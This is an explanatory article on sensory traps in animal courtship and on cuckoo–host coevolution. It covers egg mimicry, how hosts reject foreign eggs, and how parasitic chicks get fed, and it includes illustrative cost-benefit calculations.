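Swordtails are small freshwater fish whose males have a long, coloured extension on the lower edge of the tail. Female green swordtails prefer males with longer swords. Platyfish belong to the same genus but have no sword. In 1990 Basolo attached artificial swords to some male platyfish, and female platyfish preferred these males to ordinary ones.

The result fits the idea that the preference evolved before the sword, but some family trees suggested that the ancestors of platyfish had swords and later lost them. In that case, the females' preference could be left over from those ancestors. Basolo therefore tested a more distant relative, from the genus *Priapella*, whose lineage shows no sign of ever having had swords. In 1995 she reported that *Priapella* females also preferred males with artificial swords.

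Females may prefer males that look large, rather than swords as such. In 1998, Gil Rosenthal and Christopher Evans showed green swordtail females video animations of males and found that a larger body could make up for a missing sword. A general preference for apparent size would explain why females respond to a sword they have never seen. The sword would also let a male look large using less tissue, since a longer tail fin takes less to grow than a longer body.

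Such a preference can also fade. In 2002, Rosenthal, William Wagner and Ryan reported that it had weakened in a pygmy swordtail species whose ancestors had it.

### Shelter, prey and courtship

The male fiddler crab *Uca beebei* sometimes builds a mud pillar at the entrance to his burrow. Females looking for a mate walk between burrows across open mud, where predators can catch them more easily. Crabs moving about on the surface tend to head for upright objects and hide behind them. John Christy proposed that the pillar exploits this habit. A female that runs to it for cover ends up next to the male who built it, which makes her more likely to mate with him.

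The female chooses mainly by how the male waves his claw, and the pillar comes second. The pillar may also benefit her, because with cover close by she can spend less time watching for predators and more time assessing the male. It works through a response that evolved for hiding, but it does not necessarily mislead her about where to find safety.

Male water mites of the species *Neumania papillator* exploit females' hunting behaviour during courtship. A female waits among water plants with her front legs raised and grabs at small crustaceans when she feels their vibrations. A courting male produces similar vibrations by trembling his legs near her. She often turns and clutches him as she would prey, and he then deposits packets of sperm close by. Heather Proctor, who described this in 1991, found that hungry females responded more readily than well-fed ones. This is good evidence for a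 trap, because hunger should affect a response to prey more than a search for a mate.

Proctor's family tree of water mites, published the following year, was consistent with the hunting posture evolving before the trembling. By 2008 Ron could name only three examples besides the túngara frog in which a family tree indicated that the bias evolved before the trait: swordtails, water mites and a group of Mexican fish called goodeids. Biologists have suggested many more traps and biases, but for most of them the evidence about which came first is weaker.

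If a trap works by mimicking food, the best lure should depend on what the receivers eat. National Geographic's *Male characins fish for females with ant-shaped body parts* describes a test of this in a small freshwater fish whose males carry a flag-like ornament that resembles an ant. Females that had been eating ants were more likely to attack the ornaments of males from streams where ants are a large part of the diet. This suggests that the males' lures have evolved to match the local females' diet.

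### Why receivers keep the bias

Males exploit responses that females need for other purposes, and losing such a response would usually harm a female more than the occasional mistake does. A female water mite that ignored vibrations would avoid grabbing males by mistake, but she would also miss her prey. A female crab that stopped running to upright objects would no longer be drawn to males' pillars, but she would be in more danger from predators. As in other cases, false cues are rare and checking them is burdensome, but here the mistakes are even harder to avoid because one response serves two purposes.

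In their 2013 review, Ryan and Cummings go further and argue that responding to these signals often benefits the female. She has to find a mate anyway, and a signal that is easy to detect can help her find one sooner and spend less time exposed to predators. On this view, exploiting a bias means making use of it, and the receiver need not lose anything.

Some biologists objected to the hypothesis from the start. Ryan told Sridhar that Paul Sherman was especially critical, because he thought natural selection was strong enough to override any biases a species had inherited. Ryan replied that sex is only one of the many things the brain does. That explains why a female cannot lose a useful sense, but it doesn't show that her mating preferences are fixed. If females can learn or evolve to treat a male's signal differently from food, selection can act on the mating response separately. Who is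 right then depends on how easily a nervous system can separate the two responses, which probably differs between species.

The bias also has limits that restrain the sender. Humans and many other animals judge differences in proportion to the size of what they are comparing, a regularity known as Weber's law. In its usual form, the smallest difference an animal can notice is

Δ*I* = *k* × *I*,

where *I* is the strength of the stimulus and *k* is a constant. A frog that follows this rule should find two chucks much better than one, but six only slightly better than five. Karin Akre, Ryan and colleagues tested this in 2011 by giving female túngara frogs pairs of calls with different numbers of chucks. Ryan reports that the ratio between the two numbers explained 84% of the variation in how strongly females preferred the larger one, while the absolute difference explained only 12%. The figures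 for the frog-eating bats were similar, at 74% and 8%.

A male with one chuck can double his total by adding one, but a male with three must add three. Each further gain in attractiveness therefore takes more added chucks, and these continue to attract bats.

### When a trap becomes an honest signal

If a signal does harm the receiver, selection should favour resistance. In 1998, Brett Holland and William Rice proposed that this resistance could drive exaggeration, in what is called the chase-away model. A male trait exploits a bias in females, females evolve to need a stronger stimulus before they respond, and males then evolve a stronger version of the trait. The model predicts that this arms race makes females steadily less responsive to any given version of the signal. But where the bias also serves another purpose, a higher threshold would interfere with that purpose. Females that use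 the bias to find food, for example, would miss real food.

In several species of goodeids, a group of small Mexican fish, males have a yellow band along the edge of the tail that looks like a wriggling worm or damselfly larva when the tail moves. The band seems to have evolved at least six times in the group. In 2005, Constantino Macías Garcia and Elvia Ramirez compared six species, some with a conspicuous band and others with a faint band or none.

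The researchers first tested whether females found the band attractive. In every species, females spent more time near a male with a conspicuous band than near one with a plainer tail. In species without natural bands, the researchers painted bands on the males. Since even these females preferred the band, the preference probably existed before the band did.

The feeding response followed a different pattern. Fish from species with faint bands or none tended to bite at banded tails. One species without a band, *Characodon audax*, attacked a banded tail before it attacked a real damselfly larva, so the tail was a stronger stimulus than real prey. Fish from species with conspicuous bands bit much less or not at all, but the females were still attracted to banded males, so their sexual response had outlasted the feeding one. Simple resistance of the kind Holland and Rice described should have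 weakened both responses.

When a female mistakes a male's tail for food, the mistake can harm both of them. In *Foraging costs drive female resistance to a sensory trap*, Macías Garcia and Saldívar Lemus (2012) found that females foraged less efficiently when they could see an ornament that looked like food. Such losses would favour females that could tell the ornament from food and still feed normally.

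The separation looks incomplete in some species. *Xenotoca variata* did not bite the bands of its own males, but it bit more when Macías Garcia and Ramirez showed it brighter bands from other species. That looks more like a higher threshold for biting than an ability to tell tails from larvae. In pilot trials, *Ameca splendens* often bit the band when a real larva was present, but seldom otherwise.

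Macías Garcia and Ramirez argue that the band has become an honest signal because it is a burden to carry. They kept *A. splendens*, a species in which only males have the band, in outdoor ponds and measured the damage to the fishes' tails. Males had lost an average of 5.1 square millimetres of tail and females 1.6, although their tails were about the same size. Most of the males' damage was in the banded area. When the researchers clipped some males' fins, the males that regrew more tissue lost more weight. If only males in good condition can maintain a bright, undamaged band, a female can judge a male's condition from it.

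The experiments give better evidence that the band is a burden to males than that it is an honest signal. Even the link between regrowth and weight loss comes from about a dozen males and barely reached statistical significance. The researchers did not test whether females that chose brighter males had healthier young. A signal can burden males without being informative if low-quality males bear the same burden and display anyway. Stuart-Fox (2005), in *Deception and the origin of honest signals*, calls it an intriguing possibility that cheats can become honest through this kind of coevolution. For goodeids, we still lack evidence that a male's band reliably predicts something that matters to the female.

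## Cuckoo eggs: mimicry, rejection and the cost of mistakes

A reed warbler that mistakes a cuckoo's egg for its own loses its whole brood, whereas a goodeid that bites a tail by mistake loses only a little feeding time. Many hosts recognize the foreign egg and throw it out, or abandon the nest and start again. Several cuckoo species have in turn evolved eggs that closely resemble the host's.

### Model eggs in reed warbler nests

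In 1988 Nicholas Davies and Michael Brooke published experiments on reed warblers at Wicken Fen in eastern England. They imitated cuckoos by putting model eggs into the warblers' nests, changing one part of the procedure at a time. The warblers rejected models that looked unlike their own eggs much more often than models that matched. They were also more likely to reject a model that was too large, or one added at dawn or before they had started laying.

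Real cuckoos avoid all these mistakes. They lay eggs that are small for their body size, and they lay in the afternoon, after the host has begun its clutch. Placing a stuffed cuckoo on the nest also increased rejection, which probably explains why a laying cuckoo spends only about ten seconds there. Cuckoos usually remove a host egg too, but removing one did not affect whether the warblers kept the model egg.

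An egg's appearance can greatly affect whether a host rejects it. *Continuous Variation Rather than Specialization in the Egg Phenotypes of Cuckoos* reports rejection rates for a population in which researchers swapped eggs between nests. Reed warblers rejected 3.6% of natural eggs from other reed warblers, but 61.8% of eggs painted plain brown or blue. Great reed warblers, a larger related species, rejected 13.6% of natural eggs and 92.9% of painted ones.

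Common cuckoos belong to separate female lineages, called gentes, which specialise on different hosts and often lay eggs that resemble their hosts' eggs. Xu, Servedio and colleagues (2023), in *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry*, note that hosts of the best mimics reject 60 to 100% of foreign eggs, while hosts of poorer mimics reject 40% at most. An arms race should produce this pattern, but the correlation alone does not show that cuckoos caused hosts to become choosy.

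Davies and Brooke provided better evidence of this in 1989 by testing species that are hard for cuckoos to use as hosts because they nest in holes or feed their young on seeds. These birds seldom rejected odd eggs. Meadow pipits and white wagtails in Iceland, where cuckoos do not breed, were also less likely to reject odd eggs than members of the same species in Britain. The dunnock, a British host, accepts almost any egg, so cuckoos gain nothing by matching its plain blue eggs, and those that use it lay speckled eggs that look nothing like them.

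### When parasites do not match

The Asian koel, a large cuckoo, does not fit this pattern so well. *No evidence of host-specific egg mimicry in Asian koels* (Nahid, Fossøy and colleagues, 2021) compared its eggs with those of three hosts in Bangladesh. In an earlier test with blue and brown model eggs, long-tailed shrikes had rejected 75%, house crows 9.1% and common mynas none. Koels therefore had most to gain by matching the shrike's eggs, which are the smallest of the three hosts'. But the koel eggs in shrike nests were larger than those in the other hosts' nests, measuring about 31 by 23 mm, against 23 by 18 mm for the shrike's own. Koels nevertheless parasitised 55.6% of the shrike nests.

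The shrike is the koel's most recent host in the area, so the koel may not have had time to evolve eggs that match the shrike's. Nobody knows whether individual koel females specialise in one host species. If each female uses several, an egg that matched the shrike's better might match the crow's worse. Nahid and colleagues had colour measurements of koel eggs from only eight nests, none of them a crow's, so their evidence is stronger for size and shape than for colour.

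People can misjudge egg mimicry in both directions. Nahid and colleagues point out that great spotted cuckoo eggs look like magpie eggs to people, but measurements of reflected light show that they do not match. The Australian pallid cuckoo lays eggs that match particular hosts in ways people cannot see. Birds see ultraviolet light, and researchers now usually compare eggs using models of bird vision.

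### Eggs that are hard to copy

Once a parasite's eggs match well, hosts can notice smaller differences or evolve eggs that vary so much from female to female that no single fake matches them all. Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, compared these defences in hosts of the cuckoo finch in southern Zambia. They moved eggs between nests of the same species and checked whether the foreign egg remained after three days. They also combined ten measurements of colour, brightness and pattern into a single measure of how much any two eggs differed.

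Tawny-flanked prinias laid the most variable eggs, with an average distance of 0.65 between eggs from the whole sample, compared with 0.38 for red-faced cisticolas. The cisticolas were better at telling eggs apart. Spottiswoode and Stevens put the smallest difference that usually triggered rejection at 0.28 for cisticolas and 0.47 for prinias.

To find out which defence was more effective, the researchers simulated cuckoo finches laying at random in the nests of their usual host. The prinias would have rejected 49% of the parasite's eggs and the cisticolas 52%. This comparison rests on only seven cuckoo finch eggs from cisticola nests, and the egg measurements explained only about a quarter of the variation in the birds' decisions. Still, it shows how a host with crude discrimination can reject about as many parasitic eggs as one with fine discrimination.

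The effect of variable eggs is clearest in the drongo, which the African cuckoo parasitises. As a population, the cuckoos lay eggs that match the drongos' almost perfectly, but each cuckoo lays without regard to the markings on the eggs of the female whose nest it uses. *When perfection isn't enough* uses a model of the drongos' decisions to estimate that they reject 93.7% of cuckoo eggs, and that they would reject 35.9% if all drongos laid the same type of egg.

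Biologists call such individual markings egg signatures. In principle, a signature works best when a female's own eggs closely resemble one another and differ from other females' eggs. In *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes* (2021), Caves, Dixit and colleagues tested whether hosts evolve both properties together. They measured 1,942 eggs from 25 species of African warblers and weavers. Cuckoo finches or diederik cuckoos parasitised 15 of these species at the Zambian study site.

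According to Caves and colleagues, eggs can be distinctive because each feature varies widely or because ordinary values occur in unpredictable combinations. Suppose a species has three background colours and three spot sizes. If each colour always occurs with its own spot size, there are only three types of egg, and a parasite laying at random matches one nest in three. If colour and spot size vary independently, there are nine types, and the parasite matches one nest in nine.

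Parasitised species had more unpredictable combinations of egg features than unparasitised ones, but their individual features didn't vary more widely and their clutches were no more consistent. Among the parasitised species, those with the most unpredictable combinations had the least consistent clutches. Caves and colleagues suggest that one good defence removes the selection for another. If a parasite's egg seldom matches the host's closely, the host gains little by making its clutch more uniform.

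This pattern is suggestive at best. The difference between parasitised and unparasitised species was barely statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers left out two unusual species. Caves and colleagues also had results from rejection experiments for only two of the species, the prinia and the red-faced cisticola. Both fit the pattern, with unpredictable combinations and rather inconsistent clutches. Similar experiments on a species with consistent clutches and more predictable combinations, such as the desert cisticola, would show whether that defence works equally well.

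Selection can also keep several egg types in a population by favouring whichever is rare. *How can distinct egg polymorphism be maintained in the rufescent prinia* (Liang, Yang and Takasu, 2017) models this for a host in southern China whose females lay white or blue eggs, with or without spots. A host with a rare egg type escapes most parasites and leaves more young. As its type becomes common, cuckoos that match it do better, and the advantage passes to another type. The frequencies keep cycling when mutation rates are low and settle at equal shares when they are higher.

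The plaintive cuckoos that parasitize this prinia seem to lay only spotted eggs. According to the model, either spotted eggs will disappear from the host population, or cuckoos with plain eggs will appear and spread. Liang and colleagues note that such cuckoos may already exist but be too rare to have turned up in a small sample.

Signatures can fade once parasites are gone. Weavers introduced to places without their cuckoo evolved less distinctive eggs and less consistent clutches within one or two centuries. Spottiswoode and Stevens point out that the eggs changed in a way that would protect them better from the sun. A more recognisable egg may therefore be worse in other ways.

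### How a host knows its own eggs

The simplest way for a bird to find a foreign egg is to compare the eggs in its nest and remove the odd one out, a method biologists call discordancy. This needs no memory, but it fails if most of the eggs are foreign. A bird can instead compare each egg with an internal template of what its own eggs look like, which it may have inherited or learned.

Researchers can tell the two methods apart by making normal-looking eggs the minority in a nest. In Hungary, a team painted large brown spots on all but one of the eggs in 16 great reed warbler nests. In one nest the birds threw out the unpainted egg and kept the spotted ones, as expected if they were removing the odd one out. In several others they rejected spotted eggs, even though these were the majority. When the team painted every egg, birds at three of nine nests still threw out at least one. The samples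 were small, but they suggest that these warblers use both methods.

There is good evidence that some birds learn their template. In the 1990s, Arnon Lotem and colleagues found that the great reed warblers that accepted cuckoo eggs in Japan were mostly young breeders. Moskát, Bán and Hauber (2014), in *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs*, repeatedly put the same type of foreign egg into the nests of new and older breeders in Hungary. The new breeders accepted the eggs, while the older ones became more discriminating as laying went on.

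Accepting every egg at first may be sensible, because a female that has never laid does not know how much her eggs vary and may throw out her own if she starts rejecting too soon. The danger is misimprinting, in which she learns the parasite's egg as her own. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced the whole first clutch of inexperienced hosts with model eggs, and the birds later rejected their own eggs. Misimprinting would be even more harmful with chicks, because a parasite chick that ejects the host's eggs or young is soon the only chick left to learn from.

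Bluethroats showed no sign of getting better at rejecting cuckoo eggs with age, so they may inherit their template of what their own eggs look like, or learn it from the first egg they lay.

### Does rejecting one egg make a bird reject the next?

A host might also learn that parasites are around. Xu and colleagues tested this with American robins in Illinois, which reject most cowbird eggs. They gave each nest a cowbird-sized, 3D-printed egg painted like either a cowbird's or a robin's. The robins rejected 21 of 24 cowbird-like eggs and 2 of 21 robin-like ones. A day later, the researchers removed any remaining model egg and added a deep blue one, a type that robins reject about half the time.

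Robins that had first met a cowbird-like egg rejected the deep blue egg at 18 of 23 nests, compared with 9 of 20 for those that had first met a robin-like egg. The cowbird-like egg probably made the first group choosier, rather than the robin-like egg making the second group more tolerant. The second group rejected 45% of the blue eggs, close to the 42% and 54% that earlier studies found in robins without this treatment.

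Xu and colleagues then modelled mathematically how such learning would affect evolution. In the model, each host breeds twice, and egg size stands for any visible feature. She compares the two largest eggs in her nest and throws out the larger one if the difference is big enough. Her acceptance threshold is the size difference at which she throws the egg out half the time. After throwing out an egg, even one of her own, she uses a stricter threshold for her second clutch.

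In the model, moderate learning led to stricter inherited thresholds, although one might expect it to weaken selection for inborn discrimination, since birds that improve with experience need less of it to begin with. Moderate learning also led to better mimicry when parasitism was not too common, such as when cowbirds parasitised 20% of nests.

At 60% parasitism, or with very strong learning, the model cowbirds' eggs kept shrinking until they were smaller than the hosts' eggs, which worsened the match. Hosts in the model only throw out the largest egg, so a small egg is safe however odd it looks. Real hosts that reject any unusual egg would probably stop the shrinking. The model also assumes that experience carries over from one clutch to the next, whereas the robin experiment covered consecutive days at one nest.

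### When rejection pays

Even an experienced host makes mistakes, because its own eggs vary and the parasite's may fall within their range. Whether it should reject a suspect egg depends on how common parasitism is. Let *p* be the chance that a nest contains a parasite's egg, *h* the chance that the host then removes that egg, and *B* the number of young it saves by doing so. Let *f* be the chance that the host removes one of its own eggs from an unparasitised nest, and *c* the number of young it loses as a result.

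The average benefit of rejecting is *p* × *h* × *B*, and the average loss is (1 − *p*) × *f* × *c*. Rejection therefore pays if

*p* × *h* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *c*.

Solving for *p* gives the level of parasitism above which the host does better to reject:

*p* > (*f* × *c*) / (*h* × *B* + *f* × *c*).

With *B* = 4, *h* = 0.7, *f* = 0.3 and *c* = 1, this is 0.3 / 3.1, or about 10%. The calculation leaves out mistakes at parasitised nests, because a parasite chick that ejects the host's eggs will destroy them all anyway unless the host removes the parasite's egg. The other rows in the table change one or two values at a time. All the numbers are illustrative.

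| Situation | *h* | *f* | *B* | *c* | Rejection pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate match, ejecting parasite | 0.7 | 0.3 | 4 | 1 | 10% |
| Obvious fake | 0.95 | 0.01 | 4 | 1 | 0.3% |
| Close match | 0.4 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 24% |
| Moderate match, parasite that spares most of the brood | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 30% |

Mimicry makes the parasite's egg harder for the host to identify and makes the host more likely to reject one of its own eggs by mistake. Rejecting an obvious fake carries little risk even where parasites are very rare, which fits the reed warblers' very different responses to natural and painted eggs.

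Hosts can also choose how strict to be. A stricter rule catches more parasite eggs but also makes the host lose more of its own, so *h* and *f* rise together. Being slightly stricter is worthwhile only if the increase in *h*, divided by the increase in *f*, is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c* / (*p* × *B*). At 5% parasitism, with *B* = 4 and *c* = 1, that ratio is 4.75, so the stricter rule must raise the chance of catching a parasite's egg by nearly five percentage points for each point it adds to the chance of a mistake. At 30% parasitism, about 0.6 of a point is enough.

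Davies, Brooke and Alex Kacelnik made this kind of calculation for reed warblers in 1996, using estimates of the birds' errors. They concluded that rejecting a well-matched cuckoo egg benefits the warbler only when parasitism exceeds a level between about 20 and 40%. That is well above the 10% in the first row and closer to the row for a close match. Cuckoos in Britain usually parasitise a smaller share of reed warbler nests than this, so a warbler generally does best to accept a matching egg. But if it has just seen a cuckoo at its nest, *p* for that nest is much higher and rejection can be the better choice.

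*Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism* examines the same balance by estimating how often warblers without a cuckoo egg can make mistakes before accepters do better than rejecters. In the example above, with 5% of nests parasitised, accepters do better once hosts wrongly remove an egg from more than about 15% of unparasitised nests.

### Do hosts relax when cuckoos are rare?

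At Wicken Fen, cuckoos parasitised about a quarter of reed warbler nests in 1985, but only a few per cent by the mid-1990s. Brooke, Davies and David Noble reported in 1998 that the warblers' rejection of odd model eggs had fallen from about 75% to 25% over the same period. That drop was probably too fast for genetic change, so individual warblers must have been adjusting their behaviour to the local risk of parasitism.

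The direction of the change agrees with the calculation, but its size is harder to explain. The model eggs were easy to tell from the warblers' own, so rejecting them should be worthwhile even when only a few per cent of nests are parasitised. Perhaps inspecting the clutch takes time or effort that the inequality leaves out, or perhaps warblers that never see a cuckoo stop looking closely.

Some species keep rejecting foreign eggs even where parasites are absent. *Host personality and seasonal parasitism risk do not account for egg rejection* reports that azure-winged magpies rejected 90.3% of foreign eggs whether or not there were cuckoos at the breeding site, and the researchers found no parasitised nests. The rattling cisticola in Zambia, which cuckoo finches no longer seem to use at Spottiswoode and Stevens's site, still rejected 23 of 37 foreign eggs. Birds that rarely mistake their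 own eggs for foreign ones lose little by continuing to reject, so the defence can persist after parasitism stops.

In many host populations, some birds accept cuckoo eggs and others reject them. *Conditional host responses to Cuckoo Cuculus canorus parasitism* sets out two explanations. Lotem and others argued that such populations are at an equilibrium between the harm from parasites and the harm from mistakes. Stephen Rothstein argued that accepting species may not have evolved rejection yet, a view known as evolutionary lag.

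The risk of rejecting the wrong egg is a good explanation for why hosts accept a close match, but a weaker one for why they accept an egg that looks completely different. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* reports that some hosts of South African cuckoos reject odd eggs and face cuckoo eggs that closely match their own, while others apparently accept eggs that look nothing like theirs. Evolutionary lag is more plausible for the second group, especially where parasitism is recent. Both explanations can apply to one species if rejection is still spreading and mistakes slow it down.

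### The rare-enemy effect

In 1979 Richard Dawkins and John Krebs described another reason why hosts may fall behind, which they called the rare-enemy effect. Every ancestor of a living cuckoo fooled a host, while most of a warbler's ancestors may never have met a cuckoo. Selection therefore acts more strongly on the cuckoo's ability to deceive than on the warbler's ability to resist.

If cuckoos parasitise 5% of nests and a warbler nests four times in its life, the chance that it never meets a cuckoo egg is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The ability to recognise one therefore doesn't help most warblers raise more young, and any mistakes it causes mean they raise fewer.

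Liang and colleagues' model assumes that hosts accept 80% of matching eggs and 10% of eggs that differ in one feature, and that cuckoos parasitise 5% of nests. A cuckoo whose egg matches is then eight times as likely to succeed as one whose egg differs in colour. If an accepted cuckoo destroys the whole brood and rejecting an egg does the host no harm, a host keeps on average 96% of its potential young when cuckoos match its eggs and 99.5% when they don't, so it gains less than 4% by escaping the match. Because matching matters so much more to the cuckoo, egg types in the model rise and fall more sharply among cuckoos than among hosts.

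Stronger selection does not guarantee that the parasite succeeds. African cuckoos have evolved eggs that mimic the range of drongo eggs almost perfectly, but drongos probably still reject most of them, because each cuckoo egg has to match those of the particular female whose nest it is laid in.

Parasitism is common in some places. At the Hungarian sites, cuckoos parasitise 41 to 68% of great reed warbler nests, yet the warblers reject only about a third of natural cuckoo eggs. The cuckoo eggs closely match the warblers' own, and many nests receive more than one, which makes the odd-one-out method unreliable. The warblers also move between areas with more and fewer cuckoos, so selection at heavily parasitised sites may have little effect on the local birds.

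The advantage of being rare shrinks as a parasite succeeds. When common cuckoos began to use azure-winged magpies in Japan, the magpies at first seldom defended themselves. As parasitism increased, rejection rose sharply within a few decades. According to *Host personality and seasonal parasitism risk do not account for egg rejection*, this was too fast for genetic change, and the magpies could probably already recognise foreign eggs but had not needed to until then.

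## Cuckoo chicks: how they get fed and why hosts rarely reject them

A cuckoo egg that the hosts don't reject usually hatches before their own eggs. When the chick is only a few hours old, naked and blind, it pushes the hosts' eggs out of the nest. According to *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, the foster parents feed it for about 20 days in the nest and another two weeks after it leaves, and it grows to six times their weight.

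Surprisingly, one cuckoo chick can get enough food from birds that evolved to feed several much smaller chicks, and hosts that notice small differences between eggs accept a chick that looks nothing like their own. A popular explanation for both is that the chick is a supernormal stimulus, with a huge red mouth and frantic begging that parents cannot resist. Dawkins and Krebs suggested something like this in 1979, but later experiments on how warblers decide how much food to bring favour a different account.

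### One chick that sounds like a brood

Reed warblers bring a lone cuckoo about as much food as they bring an average brood of their own, and the cuckoo's size alone does not seem to explain this. In *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls*, Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998) replaced warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick that weighed as much as a young cuckoo. The warblers fed these chicks much less than they fed a cuckoo, and about as much as they fed a single chick of their own.

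To a human listener, one begging cuckoo chick sounds like a whole brood of hungry warblers. The cuckoo called 5.6 times a second, compared with about 3.6 times for a warbler brood, 0.3 times for a single warbler chick, and once for the blackbirds and thrushes.

The researchers then put a loudspeaker beside the nests that held a single blackbird or thrush. When it played cuckoo calls, the warblers fed the chick as much as they would have fed a cuckoo. Recordings of a whole warbler brood had the same effect. To check that the parents were not just responding to extra noise, the team also played recordings at nests with ordinary warbler broods. The parents brought more food when they heard the calls of a cuckoo or a whole brood, but not when they heard those of one warbler chick.

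The cuckoo's calls have this effect without copying the host's notes exactly. Butchart, Kilner and colleagues (2003) recorded chicks of four host species and of the cuckoos that specialise on them. The notes' structure differed between the hosts but not between their cuckoos.

### How parents combine what they see and hear

In *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication*, Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999) explain why a cuckoo chick has to call faster than a whole brood to get the same amount of food. Reed warbler parents judge their chicks' hunger by both the area of open mouth they see and the rate of calling they hear, which is more accurate than using either signal alone. A cuckoo has only one mouth to show, so it makes up the difference by calling faster.

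If parents simply added the two signals, a brood showing 4 units of gape and 4 units of calling would score 8. A cuckoo whose single mouth provides only 2 units of gape would need 6 units of calling to get the same amount of food. These numbers are invented, and real warblers may weigh the signals differently, but any rule of this kind lets a strong signal compensate for a weak one.

Whether this makes the cuckoo chick a supernormal stimulus depends on the comparison. The chick gets far more food than a single warbler chick does. But reed warblers evolved to feed broods, and although the cuckoo calls faster than a brood, its display as a whole brings it no more food than an average brood gets.

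Kilner and colleagues also concluded that the cuckoo succeeds by exploiting the way its hosts already respond to begging, not by mimicking a brood. A year earlier, the same three researchers had described its calls as mimicking a brood. Their later view fits the evidence better, because neither the cuckoo's gape nor its call rate matches a brood's.

The foster parents could bring more food, at least for a while, since they work harder when their brood is larger than usual. But a cuckoo needs them for about five weeks, and *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* suggests that a chick might do worse if it relied on a feeding rate the hosts had not evolved to sustain.

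A warbler chick would gain less from calling like a cuckoo than the cuckoo does. If faster calling brings more food to the whole nest, a chick with three siblings makes all the effort and gets only part of the food. Taking food from its nestmates also harms close relatives, whereas a cuckoo has no relatives in the nest. Exhausted parents may then raise fewer of the warbler chick's siblings later. Lichtenstein and Dearborn (2004) cite a comparison of bird species in which chicks begged more intensely where nestmates were likely to be less closely related.

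### Red mouths and recorded calls

Other experiments have directly tested whether the bright red mouth affects feeding. Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999), in *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*, reddened the mouths of chicks in the nests of three common hosts: robins, dunnocks and reed warblers. Parents gave the red-mouthed chicks no more food than their nestmates. Colouring the mouths of whole reed warbler broods did not make the parents bring more food either.

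*Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos* objects that such experiments did not account for how birds see colour. The criticism is fair, because a mouth that looks cuckoo-red to a person may look different to a warbler. The real colour could therefore have an effect that the artificial one lacked. Even so, a colour that strongly stimulates a bird's eye does not necessarily make parents bring more food.

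The supernormal explanation has better support in species where the parasite shares the nest with the host's chicks. In 1995 Manuel Soler and colleagues reported that magpies gave more food to great spotted cuckoo chicks than to their own. The magpies could have preferred the cuckoo chicks' features, but a chick that begs harder or reaches higher would also get more food.

Experiments with recorded calls avoid this difficulty. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which recordings of the shiny cowbird, a South American parasite, increased feeding by house wrens, which are hosts, and great tits, which are not. Common cuckoo calls also increased feeding by red-winged blackbirds, an American species that common cuckoos do not parasitise. That birds respond even when the caller's species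 has no history of parasitising them suggests that the calls exploit a widespread bias. But extra calls from ordinary chicks can also increase feeding, so the result is evidence of a supernormal stimulus only if the parasite's calls have a stronger effect than those of a comparable brood of the receiver's own young.

Tian and colleagues made a similar comparison with barn swallows in north-eastern China, where cuckoos parasitise them only occasionally. They placed a speaker within 30 cm of each nest and filmed the parents for an hour at a time while it played swallow calls, cuckoo calls or nothing. They expected cuckoo calls to increase feeding, but males fed their chicks less often during cuckoo calls than during swallow calls or silence, whether the recorded cuckoo had been raised by swallows or by Oriental reed warblers. Females fed less only when they heard the cuckoos raised by warblers.

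The experiment has some weaknesses. The swallow calls were a few decibels louder than the cuckoo calls, and every recording of a swallow-reared cuckoo came from one chick. The silent hour always came first, although the researchers tried to account for order in their analysis. Still, the results give no sign that cuckoo calls are irresistible to every songbird. *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* notes that responses also vary elsewhere, with some hosts favouring the calls of their own species, others responding to any begging call, and some even preferring features that their own chicks lack.

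### Cowbirds and their nestmates

Brown-headed cowbird chicks often get more food than the host's own young. Lichtenstein and Sealy (1998), in *Nestling competition, rather than supernormal stimulus*, concluded that cowbird chicks in yellow warbler nests succeed because they compete better for food, rather than because the parents prefer some exaggerated feature of the cowbird. Cowbirds are much larger than yellow warblers, and a large chick can push its open mouth closer to an arriving parent.

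Dearborn (1998) studied cowbird chicks in indigo bunting nests and found no evidence that they used a new kind of begging to get food. The results suggested that bunting chicks could also get more food by exaggerating their normal begging. One reason they do not may be the risk of attracting predators to the nest.

A cowbird chick can do badly when it is alone in the nest. Rivers and colleagues (2014) tested this with vireos, small American songbirds that often host cowbirds. Vireos brought a lone cowbird significantly less food than they brought a typical brood of four of their own chicks. They brought similarly little to a lone red-winged blackbird, though blackbirds are not parasites and begged at least as intensely. The researchers concluded that a single foreign chick was an inadequate stimulus for these parents.

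Kilner, Madden and Hauber (2004), in *Brood parasitic cowbird nestlings use host young to procure resources*, found that phoebe parents brought food more often when a cowbird chick shared the nest with their own, much smaller chicks, and that the cowbird grew faster as a result. This helps to explain why cowbirds do not kill the host's chicks.

Let *T*₁ be the amount of food that parents bring to a lone cowbird, *T*₃ the amount they bring to a cowbird with two nestmates, and *s* the share of it that the cowbird takes. The cowbird does better with company if

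*s* × *T*₃ > *T*₁.

If two nestmates double the food the hosts bring, a cowbird chick benefits as long as it gets more than half. It can probably get that share when its nestmates are small, but not when they are as large as it is. A common cuckoo chick that ejects its nestmates loses their help and has to attract all the food with its own display.

### False mouths on the wings

Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, an Asian species that also ejects its nestmates, makes up for its single mouth with a patch of bare yellow skin on each wing, close in colour to the inside of its mouth. When a host arrives with food, the chick raises a wing and shakes it. Tanaka and Ueda (2005), in *Horsfield's Hawk-Cuckoo Nestlings Simulate Multiple Gapes for Begging*, proposed that the patches make the hosts behave as if there were more than one chick to feed.

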